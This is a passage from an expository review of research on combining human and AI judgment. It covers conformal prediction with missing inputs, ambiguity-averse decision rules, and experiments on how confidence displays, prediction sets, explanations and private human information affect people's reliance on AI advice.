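where σ² is ordinary noise, β is the weight of the missing input and s² is the remaining uncertainty about its value. If σ and s are both 1 and β is 2, the interval has to be √5, or about 2.2, times as wide as for a complete record. An interval of the usual width, built for 90% coverage, would contain the right answer only 54% of the time.

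Zaffran and colleagues address this by removing from the past cases any input that the new case lacks, before computing the cutoff. If a patient has no lactate result, the software deletes lactate from the past records too, so the cutoff reflects how well the model does without it. The proof assumes that whether a test is missing is unrelated to the patient's condition. *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (Fan, Park and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to cases where the two are related, by filling the gaps in the past cases with a range of plausible values and then weighting some cases more than others.

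The number of possible patterns of missing data is a further obstacle. Ten inputs can be present or missing in 1,024 combinations, and a hospital may have seen many of them once or never. In *Beyond Imputation*, Fan, Vo and colleagues (2026) predicted how long patients would stay in intensive care, using test records with 50 patterns of missing inputs. With imputation and flags for the missing values, the prediction intervals contained the true length of stay 89.0% of the time overall, close to the 90% target, but this coverage was below 90% for 27 of the 50 patterns. Although some of those would fall slightly short by chance, the average shortfall across all 50 patterns was 4.9 percentage points, counting those that met the target as zero. The researchers' own method, which avoids imputation, kept the average shortfall below half a point with intervals of about the same width. It was still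 less reliable for rare patterns. Those with coverage below 85% had appeared fewer than twice, on average, among the 1,000 past cases used to set the cutoff.

A change of population can do much more damage. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease on records from a hospital in Vellore, India, and then applied them to 97 patients from Boston. Seven of the 24 inputs were missing from the Boston records, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from the Indian ones. Against a target of 90%, coverage was between 80% and 98% on the Indian test patients but only between 21% and 25% on the Boston patients.

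A doctor would have had little warning of this from the lists. One model's list contained a single answer for every Boston patient and was right for 23.7% of them. Diagnosing everyone with the disease would have given the same result, because 23.7% had it. Another model returned an empty list for about half the patients, which might at least have made a doctor suspicious. Eniolade presents the exercise as a stress test. The share of patients with the disease also fell, from 62.5% to 23.7%, so the study cannot show how much of the collapse came from the missing inputs.

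Software can check whether new cases differ from old ones, but a difference does not show how much harm to expect. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of the COVID-19 period, tried standard checks on eight prediction tasks. The checks detected a change in all eight, but the size of the change had almost no relation to the loss of coverage (correlations of 0.19 or less). The model's dependence on its most important input was a better predictor. Across 16 tasks, it had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the severity of the failure. A hospital could calculate this dependence before using a model, although 16 tasks are a small basis for a general rule.

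Some versions of conformal prediction adjust the cutoff as errors are found. This requires the hospital to learn the true outcomes soon after the predictions, which is easier for deterioration on a ward than for a disease that takes years to develop.

### When nobody knows how good the AI is

For a new tool or a new kind of question, there may be no past cases to check against. Byun and Wilder's model covers this situation and gives an exact condition under which the AI's advice is guaranteed to help. Let θ be the quantity to predict, such as the effect of a planned experiment, *H* the person's estimate and *A* the AI's. The person knows how accurate their own estimates are and can see how closely the AI's resemble them, since asking a language model for many forecasts costs little. They would have to run the experiments to learn how closely *A* follows θ, so they assume only that it does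 so to some minimum degree.

Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Let δ be the minimum covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth. The person can be certain of a gain from adding some fraction of the AI's estimate to their own if, and only if,

Cov(*H*, *A* | θ) < δ × Var(*H* | θ) / Var(*H*)

The left side is the shared-error covariance, which measures how much the person and the AI err in the same direction once the truth is fixed. The person has to use the highest value of this covariance that they consider possible. The ratio on the right is the share of the variation in the person's estimates due to error.

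Suppose the ratio is 0.5, δ is 0.4 and the variance of the AI's estimates is 1. The shared-error covariance must then stay below 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The largest reduction in mean squared error that the person can be sure of is the square of the gap between the covariance and that limit, divided by the variance of the AI's estimates.

| Shared-error covariance | Guaranteed reduction in mean squared error |
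|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 or more | None |

If the truth also has a variance of 1, the person's own mean squared error is 0.5. With no shared error, the AI is then sure to reduce it by at least 8%. At a covariance of 0.1, the guaranteed reduction falls to 2%.

When the person's estimates are scaled as in the model, the condition means that the AI's estimates must covary more with the truth than with the person's estimates. An AI may be accurate even if it mostly repeats what the person already thinks, but the person can't safely treat its agreement as new evidence.

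The requirement is this strict only because the AI's quality is unknown. Byun and Wilder show that a person who knew exactly how the AI's estimates related to the truth would benefit from any information the estimates added to their own. Suppose the shared-error covariance might be as high as 0.25, so that no gain is certain. If the AI's covariance with the truth were actually 0.6, a person who knew this could still reduce the error by 0.0225, or 4.5%. A person who knew only that the covariance with the truth was at least 0.4 would have to risk increasing the error to get that reduction.

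Byun and Wilder's evidence that people and language models share errors comes from two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events with 7,383 human forecasts, human and model errors had a correlation of 0.963. For predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was 0.216. Some of this overlap may be unavoidable, because an event that nobody expected makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

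The correlation became negative in only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model task that the researchers tried, when they asked for contrarian reasoning about the social science experiments. It fell to −0.338, and combining the AI and human forecasts gave an error of 0.00490, about 6% lower than the 0.00524 for the best prediction from human forecasts alone. The contrarian prompt also made the AI itself less accurate, raising its error from 0.0285 to 0.0351. With the ordinary prompt, the AI was more accurate, but adding its forecasts to the human ones reduced the error by less than 3%. A hospital that picks an advisory tool only by its accuracy could therefore choose one that adds less to what its doctors already know.

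### Unknown probabilities and cautious rules

The 34% risk in the lactate example assumes that high and low results are equally likely. A hospital with few similar patients on record might know only that the chance of a high result is between 10% and 60%. The patient's risk would then be anywhere from 9% to 40%, a range that includes the 30% alert threshold.

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg argued that reasonable people treat unknown probabilities differently from known ones. His best-known example is an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they think black has less than a one-in-three chance. Yet they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think black has more than a one-in-three chance. No single set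 of probabilities fits both choices. In both cases people choose the bet whose odds they know, and Ellsberg considered this behavior deliberate and orderly.

The *maxmin* rule makes this caution precise. The decision-maker considers every set of probabilities that seems possible, finds the worst expected result of each option, and picks the option whose worst expected result is best. The rule picks red over black because a bet on red wins one time in three, while a bet on black might have no chance of winning. It also gives the second choice, "black or yellow", because that bet always wins two times in three, while "red or yellow" might win only one time in three. In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions chooses as if by this rule. One condition is that someone who is indifferent between two bets likes hedging with a mixture of them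 at least as much as taking either one.

Suppose that on the ward a missed decline means a loss of 100 units, and a visit that would prevent the harm means a loss of 30. Without a visit, the expected loss is between 9 and 40. Under the maxmin rule, the hospital compares the worst case, 40, with the certain loss of 30 and sends the doctor. Someone who used the middle of the range for lactate, a 35% chance of a high result, would expect a loss of 25 and not send the doctor. Unknown probabilities therefore strengthen the case for review when the doctor's performance is well known and the AI's is not. If the hospital knows even less about how well its doctors perform on such cases, the same rule can favor the AI.

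A prediction set lists possible answers without their probabilities. Hullman and colleagues cite a finding that such sets are optimal for people who want the best worst-case outcome, but they point out that a particular decision may call for something else. Experiments are needed to show how people use the sets.

The main objection to the maxmin rule is that it can lead people to refuse useful information, even when it is free. The statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never makes the expected result worse for someone who assigns a definite probability to everything. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) examines why people who assign ranges of probabilities can't count on this.

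A missing test result can produce the problem. Suppose 20% of a ward's patients deteriorate and half have no lactate result. The doctor has just arrived and doesn't know whether patients here go untested because they look well or because they are too ill for the procedure. Either 5% of the untested patients and 35% of the tested ones deteriorate, or the reverse. Before checking for a lactate result, the doctor knows the risk is 20%, so leaving the patient alone has an expected loss of 20, compared with 30 for a visit. After checking, the risk could be 5% or 35%, whether or not there is a result. The maxmin rule goes by the worst case, in which leaving the patient alone has an expected loss of 35, so it recommends a visit either way. The expected loss rises from 20 to 30, so by the doctor's own rule it would have been better not to check.

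One response is to choose a plan before looking at the evidence and stick to it. The plan with the best worst case is to visit nobody, with an expected loss of 20, but sticking to it means not visiting a patient whose risk may be 35%. Bradley and Steele argue that the right response depends on how rational people should make a series of decisions. They prefer theories that permit people to avoid free evidence over theories that require them to.

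The hospital could also find out what an empty field means in its own records. If past records showed that 5% of untested patients and 35% of tested patients deteriorate, the doctor could visit only the tested patients. The expected loss would fall to 17.5, less than without looking at all.

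## Experiments that show people how unsure the AI is

The calculations so far assume that a doctor who learns how unsure the AI is will respond sensibly. To test this, researchers give people recommendations with or without some sign of the AI's confidence. They measure both how often people follow the advice and how often their final answers are right, because seeing the AI's confidence can change what people do without making them more accurate.

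Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found this in an early experiment. They hired 72 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to guess whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, and how often people with each characteristic earned that much. After guessing, they got information from an AI and chose between their own answer and the AI's. Half of them also saw how often the AI was right about similar people, such as 8 times out of 10. These figures were well calibrated, and the 40 cases were spread evenly over confidence levels from 50% to 100%.

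Showing the AI's confidence changed how participants relied on it, as intended. Participants who could not see the AI's confidence adopted its answers about equally often at every confidence level. Those who could see it adopted them much more often when confidence was above 80%, and apparently a little less often when it was below 60%. The same thing happened in a version where participants had to decide whether to hand the case to the AI without seeing its answer.

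Showing the confidence figure did not significantly improve the accuracy of participants' final answers. Their own guesses were right 65% of the time and the AI's 75%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the figure didn't help because people and the AI found the same cases hard. When the AI was confident, participants had usually reached the same answer already, so there was little to correct, and when it was unsure, their own guesses were no better. For patient A in the earlier triage example, too, a warning that the AI is unsure would be accurate but almost useless, because the doctor is nearly as likely to be wrong.

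Half of the participants worked with an AI that lacked one of the eight facts, whether the individual was married. The researchers told them about this gap, which they could fill themselves. It had no significant effect on how often they used the AI's answers. But the missing fact made little difference to the AI's accuracy on ordinary test cases, which was 83% without it and 84% with it. The result is therefore little evidence of how people respond when a gap makes the advice much less accurate.

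Showing people the AI's probabilities improved their accuracy in an experiment by Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023), reported in *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*. They asked 201 people recruited online to name the plant or animal in 32 photographs, choosing from six labels. On their own, participants were right 36% of the time. They then saw the AI's ranking of the labels, and about half of them also saw the probability of each label as a number and a colored bar. Accuracy was 52% with the ranking alone and 57% with the probabilities. Participants' confidence was almost the same in the two groups (56% and 58%). The study did not measure how often people followed right and wrong advice.

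The result probably differs from that of the income task because of how much more accurate the AI was than the participants. Anyone who always chose its first label would have been right 59% of the time, far more often than participants working alone. The probabilities may have helped mainly by getting people to follow the AI more closely. If so, a display that exaggerated the AI's confidence might help too. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier survey in which presenting an AI as more confident than it was could make people's final decisions more accurate. On a hospital ward, the same exaggeration would make it harder to notice that a lactate result was missing.

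### Confidence when experts disagree

Experts have less to gain from copying the AI. A confidence figure is most useful to them if it helps them tell who is right when they and the AI disagree. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with 16 different AI systems. On some questions, a team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AIs with confidence scores and short explanations, and then gave a final answer.

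The teams did better with AI than people or AI did alone. They failed to adopt a correct suggestion in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped, and gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion in 1.7%. But when a team and an AI disagreed, the AI's confidence score was hardly better than chance at showing which answer was right.

The scores were poorly calibrated, but good calibration would not necessarily have solved the problem. Suppose an AI gives 90% confidence on each of 100 questions and gets 90 right. A player also gets 90 right, and the two make their mistakes independently. Both will be right on 81 questions and both wrong on 1. Of the other 18, the AI alone is right on 9 and the player alone on 9. So the AI is right on only half of those 18 questions, even though its 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated over all 100.

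An AI's agreement could also mislead the teams. When one of the two AIs gave the same wrong answer as a team, the team failed to adopt a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. A doctor who checks a doubtful recommendation with a second AI could make the same mistake, particularly if both AIs are missing the same test result.

### Lists of possible answers

A conformal prediction set is a list of possible answers that is longer when the model is less sure. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial with 450 people and three tasks. Participants had to recognize an object in a photograph that appeared for 0.22 seconds, name the emotion in a Reddit comment, or decide whether a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to a politician, a sports team or something else. For each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 always saw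 the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal prediction set. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, and participants knew how often.

People with prediction sets were moderately more accurate than people with three-answer lists in all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with the sets and 55.4% with the lists. On average, people also relied on the sets about as much as they should have. They chose an answer from the set 95%, 92% and 99% of the time in the three tasks, when its stated chance of containing the right answer was 94%, 92% and 98%. Response times showed no consistent pattern.

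The sets helped most when they contained a single answer. Longer sets tended to appear in cases that people working alone also found hard, as in the income task. The sets were therefore better at showing people when they could safely follow the model than at helping them when it was unsure. Cresswell and colleagues confirmed part of this by rerunning the emotion task with a method that produced longer sets. Fewer sets contained a single answer, and accuracy fell to 56.9%.

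The model's first choice alone would have been right more often than the assisted participants on two of the three tasks. On the emotion task, it was right 67.2% of the time. In the photograph task, the model was bad at recognizing some objects, such as bandages and buckets, and people using prediction sets tended to do worse on these objects than people working alone. The stated 94% was an average over all objects, so it was not guaranteed for any particular one.

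The trial compared two kinds of list, and the researchers withheld the model's probabilities from everyone, so it cannot show whether a list works better than a probability. Theory doesn't settle the question either. Hullman and colleagues point out that the best way to use a prediction set is not fully defined. A doctor who sees "stable" and "deteriorating" might treat them as equally likely, prepare for the worse one, or use the list only to rule out other answers.

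Designers also have to decide whether people may choose an answer that is not on the AI's list. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested this with 2,751 people, who made 194,407 judgments about pictures. Some people had to choose from the list. The system encouraged others to do so but let them choose a different answer. People were more accurate when they had to choose from the list, even though this guaranteed a wrong answer whenever the list left out the right one.

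An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the list contains the right answer in 90 of 100 cases, and a person chooses an answer outside it in 10 cases. In 2 of those 10, the list lacks the right answer and the person finds it. In the other 8, the list contains the right answer, and the person would have picked it 6 times if they had to choose from the list. Letting the person go outside the list therefore gains 2 right answers and loses 6.

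The restriction can still harm people who would have been right on their own. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, developed a way to keep such harm below a chosen frequency. Using human answers from two studies, they found a trade-off between improving accuracy and avoiding this harm.

When data are missing, the harm could fall on a few patients. In the invented hospital from the previous section, the lists included the right answer for only 45% of the patients without a lactate result. Doctors who had to choose from the list would get the answer wrong for the other 55%, even if a patient's real problem was obvious at the bedside.

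### Numbers, explanations and hedges

Language models usually give advice in fluent text, which may make it seem more reliable than it is. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation. They gave 27 people visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern was missing. Participants answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation, which was either text written by a language model or a heat map of the parts of the image that mattered most.

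Seeing the AI's explanations made participants more confident in their answers but not more accurate. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when participants saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same (48.8%) when they saw the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after the answer (3.66 to 3.61 on a five-point scale) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

In a second experiment, 100 people solved puzzles of the same kind with different forms of AI help or none, and the researchers chose puzzles so that the AI was right 60% of the time. People who saw explanations written by a language model followed right advice 84.2% of the time but corrected only 16.2% of the wrong advice. People who saw the probability of each answer followed right advice less often (75.8%) and corrected more of the wrong advice (37.5%). With 20 people per group, these differences were not statistically significant.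 The four groups with AI help had similar accuracy, between 53.5% and 60.5%, compared with 24.6% for people without it.

The results were different for verbal reasoning. Another 80 people answered questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, with an AI that was again right 60% of the time.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
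|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations clearly helped here, perhaps because a verbal argument is easier to check against the question than a description of a visual pattern. People still failed to correct more than half of the wrong advice.

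The row for probabilities shows that a sign of doubt can lower reliance on right and wrong advice alike. People who saw probabilities followed right advice 7.5 percentage points less often than people who saw only the answer, and corrected wrong advice 7.5 points more often. Because the AI was right in 60% of cases, accuracy lost 0.6 × 7.5 = 4.5 points from the first effect and gained 0.4 × 7.5 = 3 points from the second. Overall accuracy therefore fell by 1.5 points, too small a difference to distinguish from chance in groups of 20.

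The same change in behavior would matter more with a better AI. If the advice were right 90% of the time, the loss would be 6.75 points and the gain 0.75, so accuracy would fall by 6 points. If the advice were right only 40% of the time, accuracy would rise by 1.5 points. A warning that makes people more skeptical of all advice therefore helps only when the AI is wrong often enough. With a good AI, a warning helps only if it makes people doubt wrong advice much more than right advice.

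Cautious language can also have the opposite effect on reliance. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) ran a field study with 51 gig drivers, who use their own cars to carry passengers or deliver food for companies such as Uber and DoorDash. The drivers used a tool that recommended when to work and estimated how much they would earn. One version gave average earnings for the week and each hour, and another replaced the weekly figure with daily ones. A third added a range, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of earnings. The fourth gave the same range but hedged it, describing what a driver following the schedule would earn "on average" rather than what "you will earn".

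Ranges increased drivers' trust, although the researchers had expected them to reduce it by drawing attention to possible errors. Hedged wording and more detailed estimates made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when they did not trust it much. Both trust and willingness to rely depended on how accurate the drivers thought the estimates were. These results concern attitudes and reliance, and do not show that the drivers chose better hours.

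A range may be more useful to a driver than a probability is to someone taking a test. Earnings vary with demand however much data the tool has, and a driver who expects an occasional bad week can budget for it. A bad week that falls within the range also does not look like a mistake by the tool. Someone taking a test must choose one answer and cannot prepare for several outcomes.

### Choosing when to show advice

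In the visual puzzles, a simple rule would have used the AI's probabilities better than the participants did. Cohen and colleagues took the answers of the group that had seen the probabilities and substituted the AI's answer whenever its most likely option was far enough ahead of the next. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. The researchers calculated this afterwards and did not test it on new people, but it suggests that participants sometimes overrode the AI when they should have followed it.

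Another approach leaves every decision to the person but shows the AI's advice only when it is likely to help. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, call this *selective disclosure*. For a case with known facts *x*, let *r*₀(*x*) be the chance that people get it wrong without the advice and *r*₁(*x*) the chance that they get it wrong with it. The value of showing the advice is

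VoI(*x*) = *r*₀(*x*) − *r*₁(*x*)

The value of showing advice can be negative. If people are wrong about one kind of case 10% of the time on their own and 15% of the time with advice, showing it raises their error rate by 5 percentage points. Giacchetta and colleagues prove that when advice is available for only a limited share of cases, the best policy is to show it where its value is highest, and never where its value is negative. This rule resembles the earlier one for assigning cases to doctors, except that the comparison is between the same group of people with and without advice.

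The two error rates are hard to measure because one person can't judge the same case for the first time under both conditions, so the researchers use cases that different people have judged under each. If they estimate the value badly, the policy could be worse than never showing advice, but they prove a limit on the damage. With a minimum value of zero, the error rate can rise by at most √*B* × *ε*, where *B* is the share of cases in which the software shows the advice and *ε* is the typical (root mean square) error of the estimated values. For example, if the software shows advice in 25% of cases and *ε* is 10 percentage points, the error rate can rise by at most 0.5 × 10 = 5 points.

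In two studies with people, automatically showing the AI's prediction in selected cases worked as well as or better than letting participants decide when to ask for it, depending on the task. Participants may have been less inclined to follow a prediction that appeared automatically than one they had requested, which would have reduced the benefit of choosing the right cases.

### A heart-sound classifier that failed without warning

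In the experiments above, people usually had some sign of the AI's uncertainty or could at least learn from feedback. By contrast, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 48 participants were not told that the AI they were using had become less reliable. The paper calls them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The others were 19 residents and 11 experienced doctors.

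Participants listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds, saw a visual display of each, and classified each heart as normal or abnormal. They had read that the AI was 96% accurate in validation. The researchers edited its recommendations so that 9 of the first 10 were right, then 6 of the next 10, then 5, then none. In the last 10 cases, the display also came from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

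Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The others had to give their own answer first, then saw the recommendation and could change it. Psychologists call this kind of requirement *cognitive forcing*. It is supposed to make people think about the evidence before the AI's recommendation influences them.

Participants' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was right 90% of the time in the first block, so human review lowered accuracy there. In the later blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than participants working unaided. The unaided comparison came from the group that answered before seeing the AI's advice, and the accuracy of those initial answers did not decline significantly over the four blocks.

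Forming a view first did not protect participants from bad advice as intended. In the last block, when every recommendation was wrong, participants who answered first got 52% of the cases right, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. Each case had only two possible answers, so every wrong answer in that block matched the AI's, which means the group that answered first agreed with the bad advice 48% of the time.

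After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 participants, three in each group, reported noticing that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, the number rose to 18. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, although the AI had gone from 90% right to always wrong.

Participants in the group that answered first lost confidence in their own unaided answers, even though those answers were no less accurate. Their confidence in themselves fell before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the stated 96% accuracy led people to question their own judgment when they disagreed with the system.

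The doctors had almost no evidence except their disagreements with the AI, because the trial's steps did not include telling them the right answer. Suppose a doctor working alone is right 80% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the AI. The table shows what the doctor would see on average in each block.

| AI's accuracy | Disagreements in 10 cases | AI right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
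| 90% | 2.6 | 69% |
| 60% | 4.4 | 27% |
| 50% | 5.0 | 20% |
| 0% | 8.0 | 0% |

When the doctor and the AI disagree in the first block, the doctor should usually accept the AI's answer. In the second block, the doctor should usually reject it, but the only visible sign of the change is about two more disagreements in ten cases. Someone who believes the AI is 96% accurate could easily attribute those to difficult recordings. Eight disagreements in ten cases are harder to explain that way, but by then participants had spent 30 cases losing confidence in their own hearing.

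The AI in the trial always got worse in the same order, so the researchers could not rule out that the order affected the results. The mismatched displays in the last block may have confused participants as well as warned them. Participants knew little about the patients beyond age group and sex, while a doctor at the bedside might notice breathlessness or swollen ankles. On the other hand, real failures are often subtler than a system that is always wrong, and doctors on a ward are busier.

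Schlicker and colleagues recommend that AI systems show their uncertainty and that hospitals and developers monitor the systems for malfunctions. A confidence display would help during a malfunction only if the malfunction also lowered the confidence shown. In the kidney disease study, one model's lists would have looked reassuring for every Boston patient, although most of the lists were wrong.

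Monitoring is more promising because a hospital can combine many doctors' cases. Under the assumptions in the table, a fall in the AI's accuracy from 90% to 60% would raise disagreements in 200 cases from about 52 to 88. The hospital could see this rise without waiting for the true diagnoses if doctors recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's. Asking doctors to answer first could therefore be useful even though it did not help the individual doctors in the trial.

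### When a display of uncertainty helps

Most of this research uses short tasks and people without special training. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, mostly published between 2023 and 2025, that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Twenty used novices, and seven used a simulated AI. Interventions such as explanations improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six.

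Researchers who know the right answers can score everyone's decisions, but they can also give participants feedback that real users rarely get. In the income and prediction-set experiments, participants saw the right answer after every case, so they could learn how reliable the AI's confidence was. A doctor may have to wait days to find out whether a patient deteriorates, and if treatment prevents it, may never know whether the warning was right. The AI also made many mistakes in the experiments, which gave participants more reason to stay alert than a doctor who sees one mistake in a hundred recommendations.

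Another difference probably makes displays look less useful than they could be. When the AI was unsure, participants could do little except make their own guess, which was often no better than the AI's. Most of the displays showed how unsure the AI was but not why, and none gave people a way to get a missing fact from someone else. In contrast, a doctor who sees "lactate pending, normal value assumed" can call the laboratory.

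Showing people how unsure the AI is will most likely help when its confidence is a good guide to whether it is right in cases where they disagree with it, and when they can do better than guess. If the AI is much more accurate than the person, high confidence can still be a useful sign to follow it. Low confidence is useful mainly to someone who has other information or can get it.

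## Experiments in which the person knows something the AI does not

A nurse who sees that a patient has turned gray has information that an early warning score lacks. Suppose the score gives a group of patients with identical vital signs a 20% risk of deteriorating. One in five looks gray and has a 60% risk, while the others have a 10% risk. As before, a missed decline means a loss of 100 units, and a visit prevents the harm but means a loss of 30. A doctor who uses only the score visits nobody, and the expected loss is 20 per patient. A doctor who also listens to the nurse visits only the gray patients, and the expected loss falls to 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14.

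A better model with the same inputs could not save those 6 units, because the inputs are identical for these patients. This makes private information the strongest theoretical reason for human review. A doctor whose only advantage is interpreting the record well would lose it to a better model. *Judgmental Versus Statistical Prediction* proposes more generally that whether people or statistical models predict better depends on how much contextual information there is and who has it.

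*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that an AI's advice, like other freely available evidence, can't hurt someone who combines it perfectly with their own information. When real people do worse with advice, they must be combining the two imperfectly. Researchers can study this by giving people a fact that the AI doesn't have.

### Hiring with one fact missing

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people recruited online to act as hiring managers. Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit, and a formula determined who should be hired. Personality fit represented what an interviewer learns by meeting someone, and it had the largest weight in the formula (1.5, against 1.2 for experience and 1 for education). The AI, a version of Google's Gemini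 2.5 Pro, was not given this score.

Participants and the AI learned from the same ten past hiring decisions. For the first 20 candidates, neither the participants nor the AI saw scores for personality fit. Before the next 20, the researchers showed participants the past decisions again with these scores included and told them that the AI did not have the scores. For every candidate, participants decided alone, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision but did not find out which ones were correct.

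One group saw only the recommendation. The other two also saw the AI's reasoning, which consisted of either one line of argument or three.

| Shown with the recommendation | Agreed with the AI, without the extra fact | Agreed with the AI, with the extra fact | Accuracy gained from the extra fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief reasoning | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
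| Extensive reasoning | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

People relied less on the AI when they knew something it didn't, and they became much more accurate. But those who saw the AI's reasoning reduced their reliance too little. Their agreement with it fell by about 9 percentage points, compared with 11.5 for those who saw no reasoning, and their accuracy improved less. Seeing one argument increased agreement about as much as seeing three. Deciding alone first did not prevent this overreliance, nor did it protect the doctors in the heart-sound trial.

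An example from the experiment suggests why the reasoning was a poor guide. The AI recommended rejecting a candidate who scored 1 for education and 3 for experience. Its brief reasoning was that the employer had rejected someone with the same experience and much better education. But the employer had also hired someone with that better education and less experience. Of two other past candidates with identical scores on both measures, the employer hired one and rejected the other, a difference that only personality fit or chance could explain. Personality fit, which the AI could not see, might therefore also have decided the rejection it cited.

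The paper's title makes the effect sound larger than it was. Participants who saw reasoning still gained 82% to 89% as much accuracy as the others did. Chen and colleagues also report that reasoning made people slightly more accurate in the first half, when following the AI was usually sensible, so part of the shortfall may come from this better start. Some agreement was also correct, since even a participant who made no mistakes would have agreed with the AI whenever it was right.

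Real interviewers have only an impression of someone's personality, which may be harder to defend than a score of 4 out of 5 when a written argument contradicts it. Experts may also react differently. Chen and colleagues suggest that confidence in their own knowledge might make them rely less on the AI, while reasoning full of their field's jargon might make them rely on it more.

### Averaging one's own view with the advice

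People may underuse private information because they give an algorithm's advice the same weight in every case. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call this *naive advice weighting*. A person takes a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, and the weights stay the same whether or not the person knows something the algorithm does not.

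Suppose an algorithm forecasts sales of 100 units for each of two products. The forecast for the first product is right, but a store manager with no extra information about it would have guessed 120. For the second, the manager knows about a promotion missing from the algorithm's data and correctly expects sales of 160. Averaging the manager's figures with the algorithm's gives 110 and 130, so the errors are 10 and 30. Giving the manager's figures more weight would reduce the second error but increase the first. The manager would do better to accept the algorithm's forecast for the first product and add 60 to it for the second.

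Balakrishnan and colleagues asked people to forecast demand for 20 products after showing them an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended toward naive advice weighting, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling people what information the algorithm uses (*feature transparency*) reduced the error by 25%, even though the algorithm's workings stayed hidden. In a third, encouraging people to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information reduced the error by 34%.

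*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes a similar approach, in which people are asked how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it did not use, instead of being asked for their own forecast. The paper proves mathematically that this gives more accurate predictions when human judgment contains random error. In the sales example, the manager had nothing to add about the product, so asking only for an adjustment would have kept the mistaken guess of 120 out of the forecast. On the ward, software could ask the nurse how much a patient's gray color should raise the estimated risk, instead of asking the nurse to estimate the whole risk.

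### House prices and reminders of what is missing

A person and an AI together can do better than either alone when the person has information the AI lacks. In *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams*, Hemmer, Vössing and colleagues (2022) asked people to estimate the prices of 15 houses in southern California. An AI predicted each price from the address, floor area and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Of the 101 participants in the analysis, 48 also saw a photograph of each house. The researchers told everyone that the AI had not used the photographs. Participants gave their own estimate, saw the AI's prediction with a range of likely prices, and then adjusted the prediction.

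| | Average error without the photograph | Average error with the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| Person adjusting the AI's prediction | $160,095 | $148,009 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | (not shown to the AI) |

People improved on the AI's predictions by about 9% when they had the photograph, but without it their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The photograph reduced the error by about $51,000 for people working alone but by only $12,000 once they had the AI's prediction. Some of what it showed, such as the size of the house, was already in the AI's data, which may explain the smaller reduction. Participants may also have adjusted the AI's prediction too little, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

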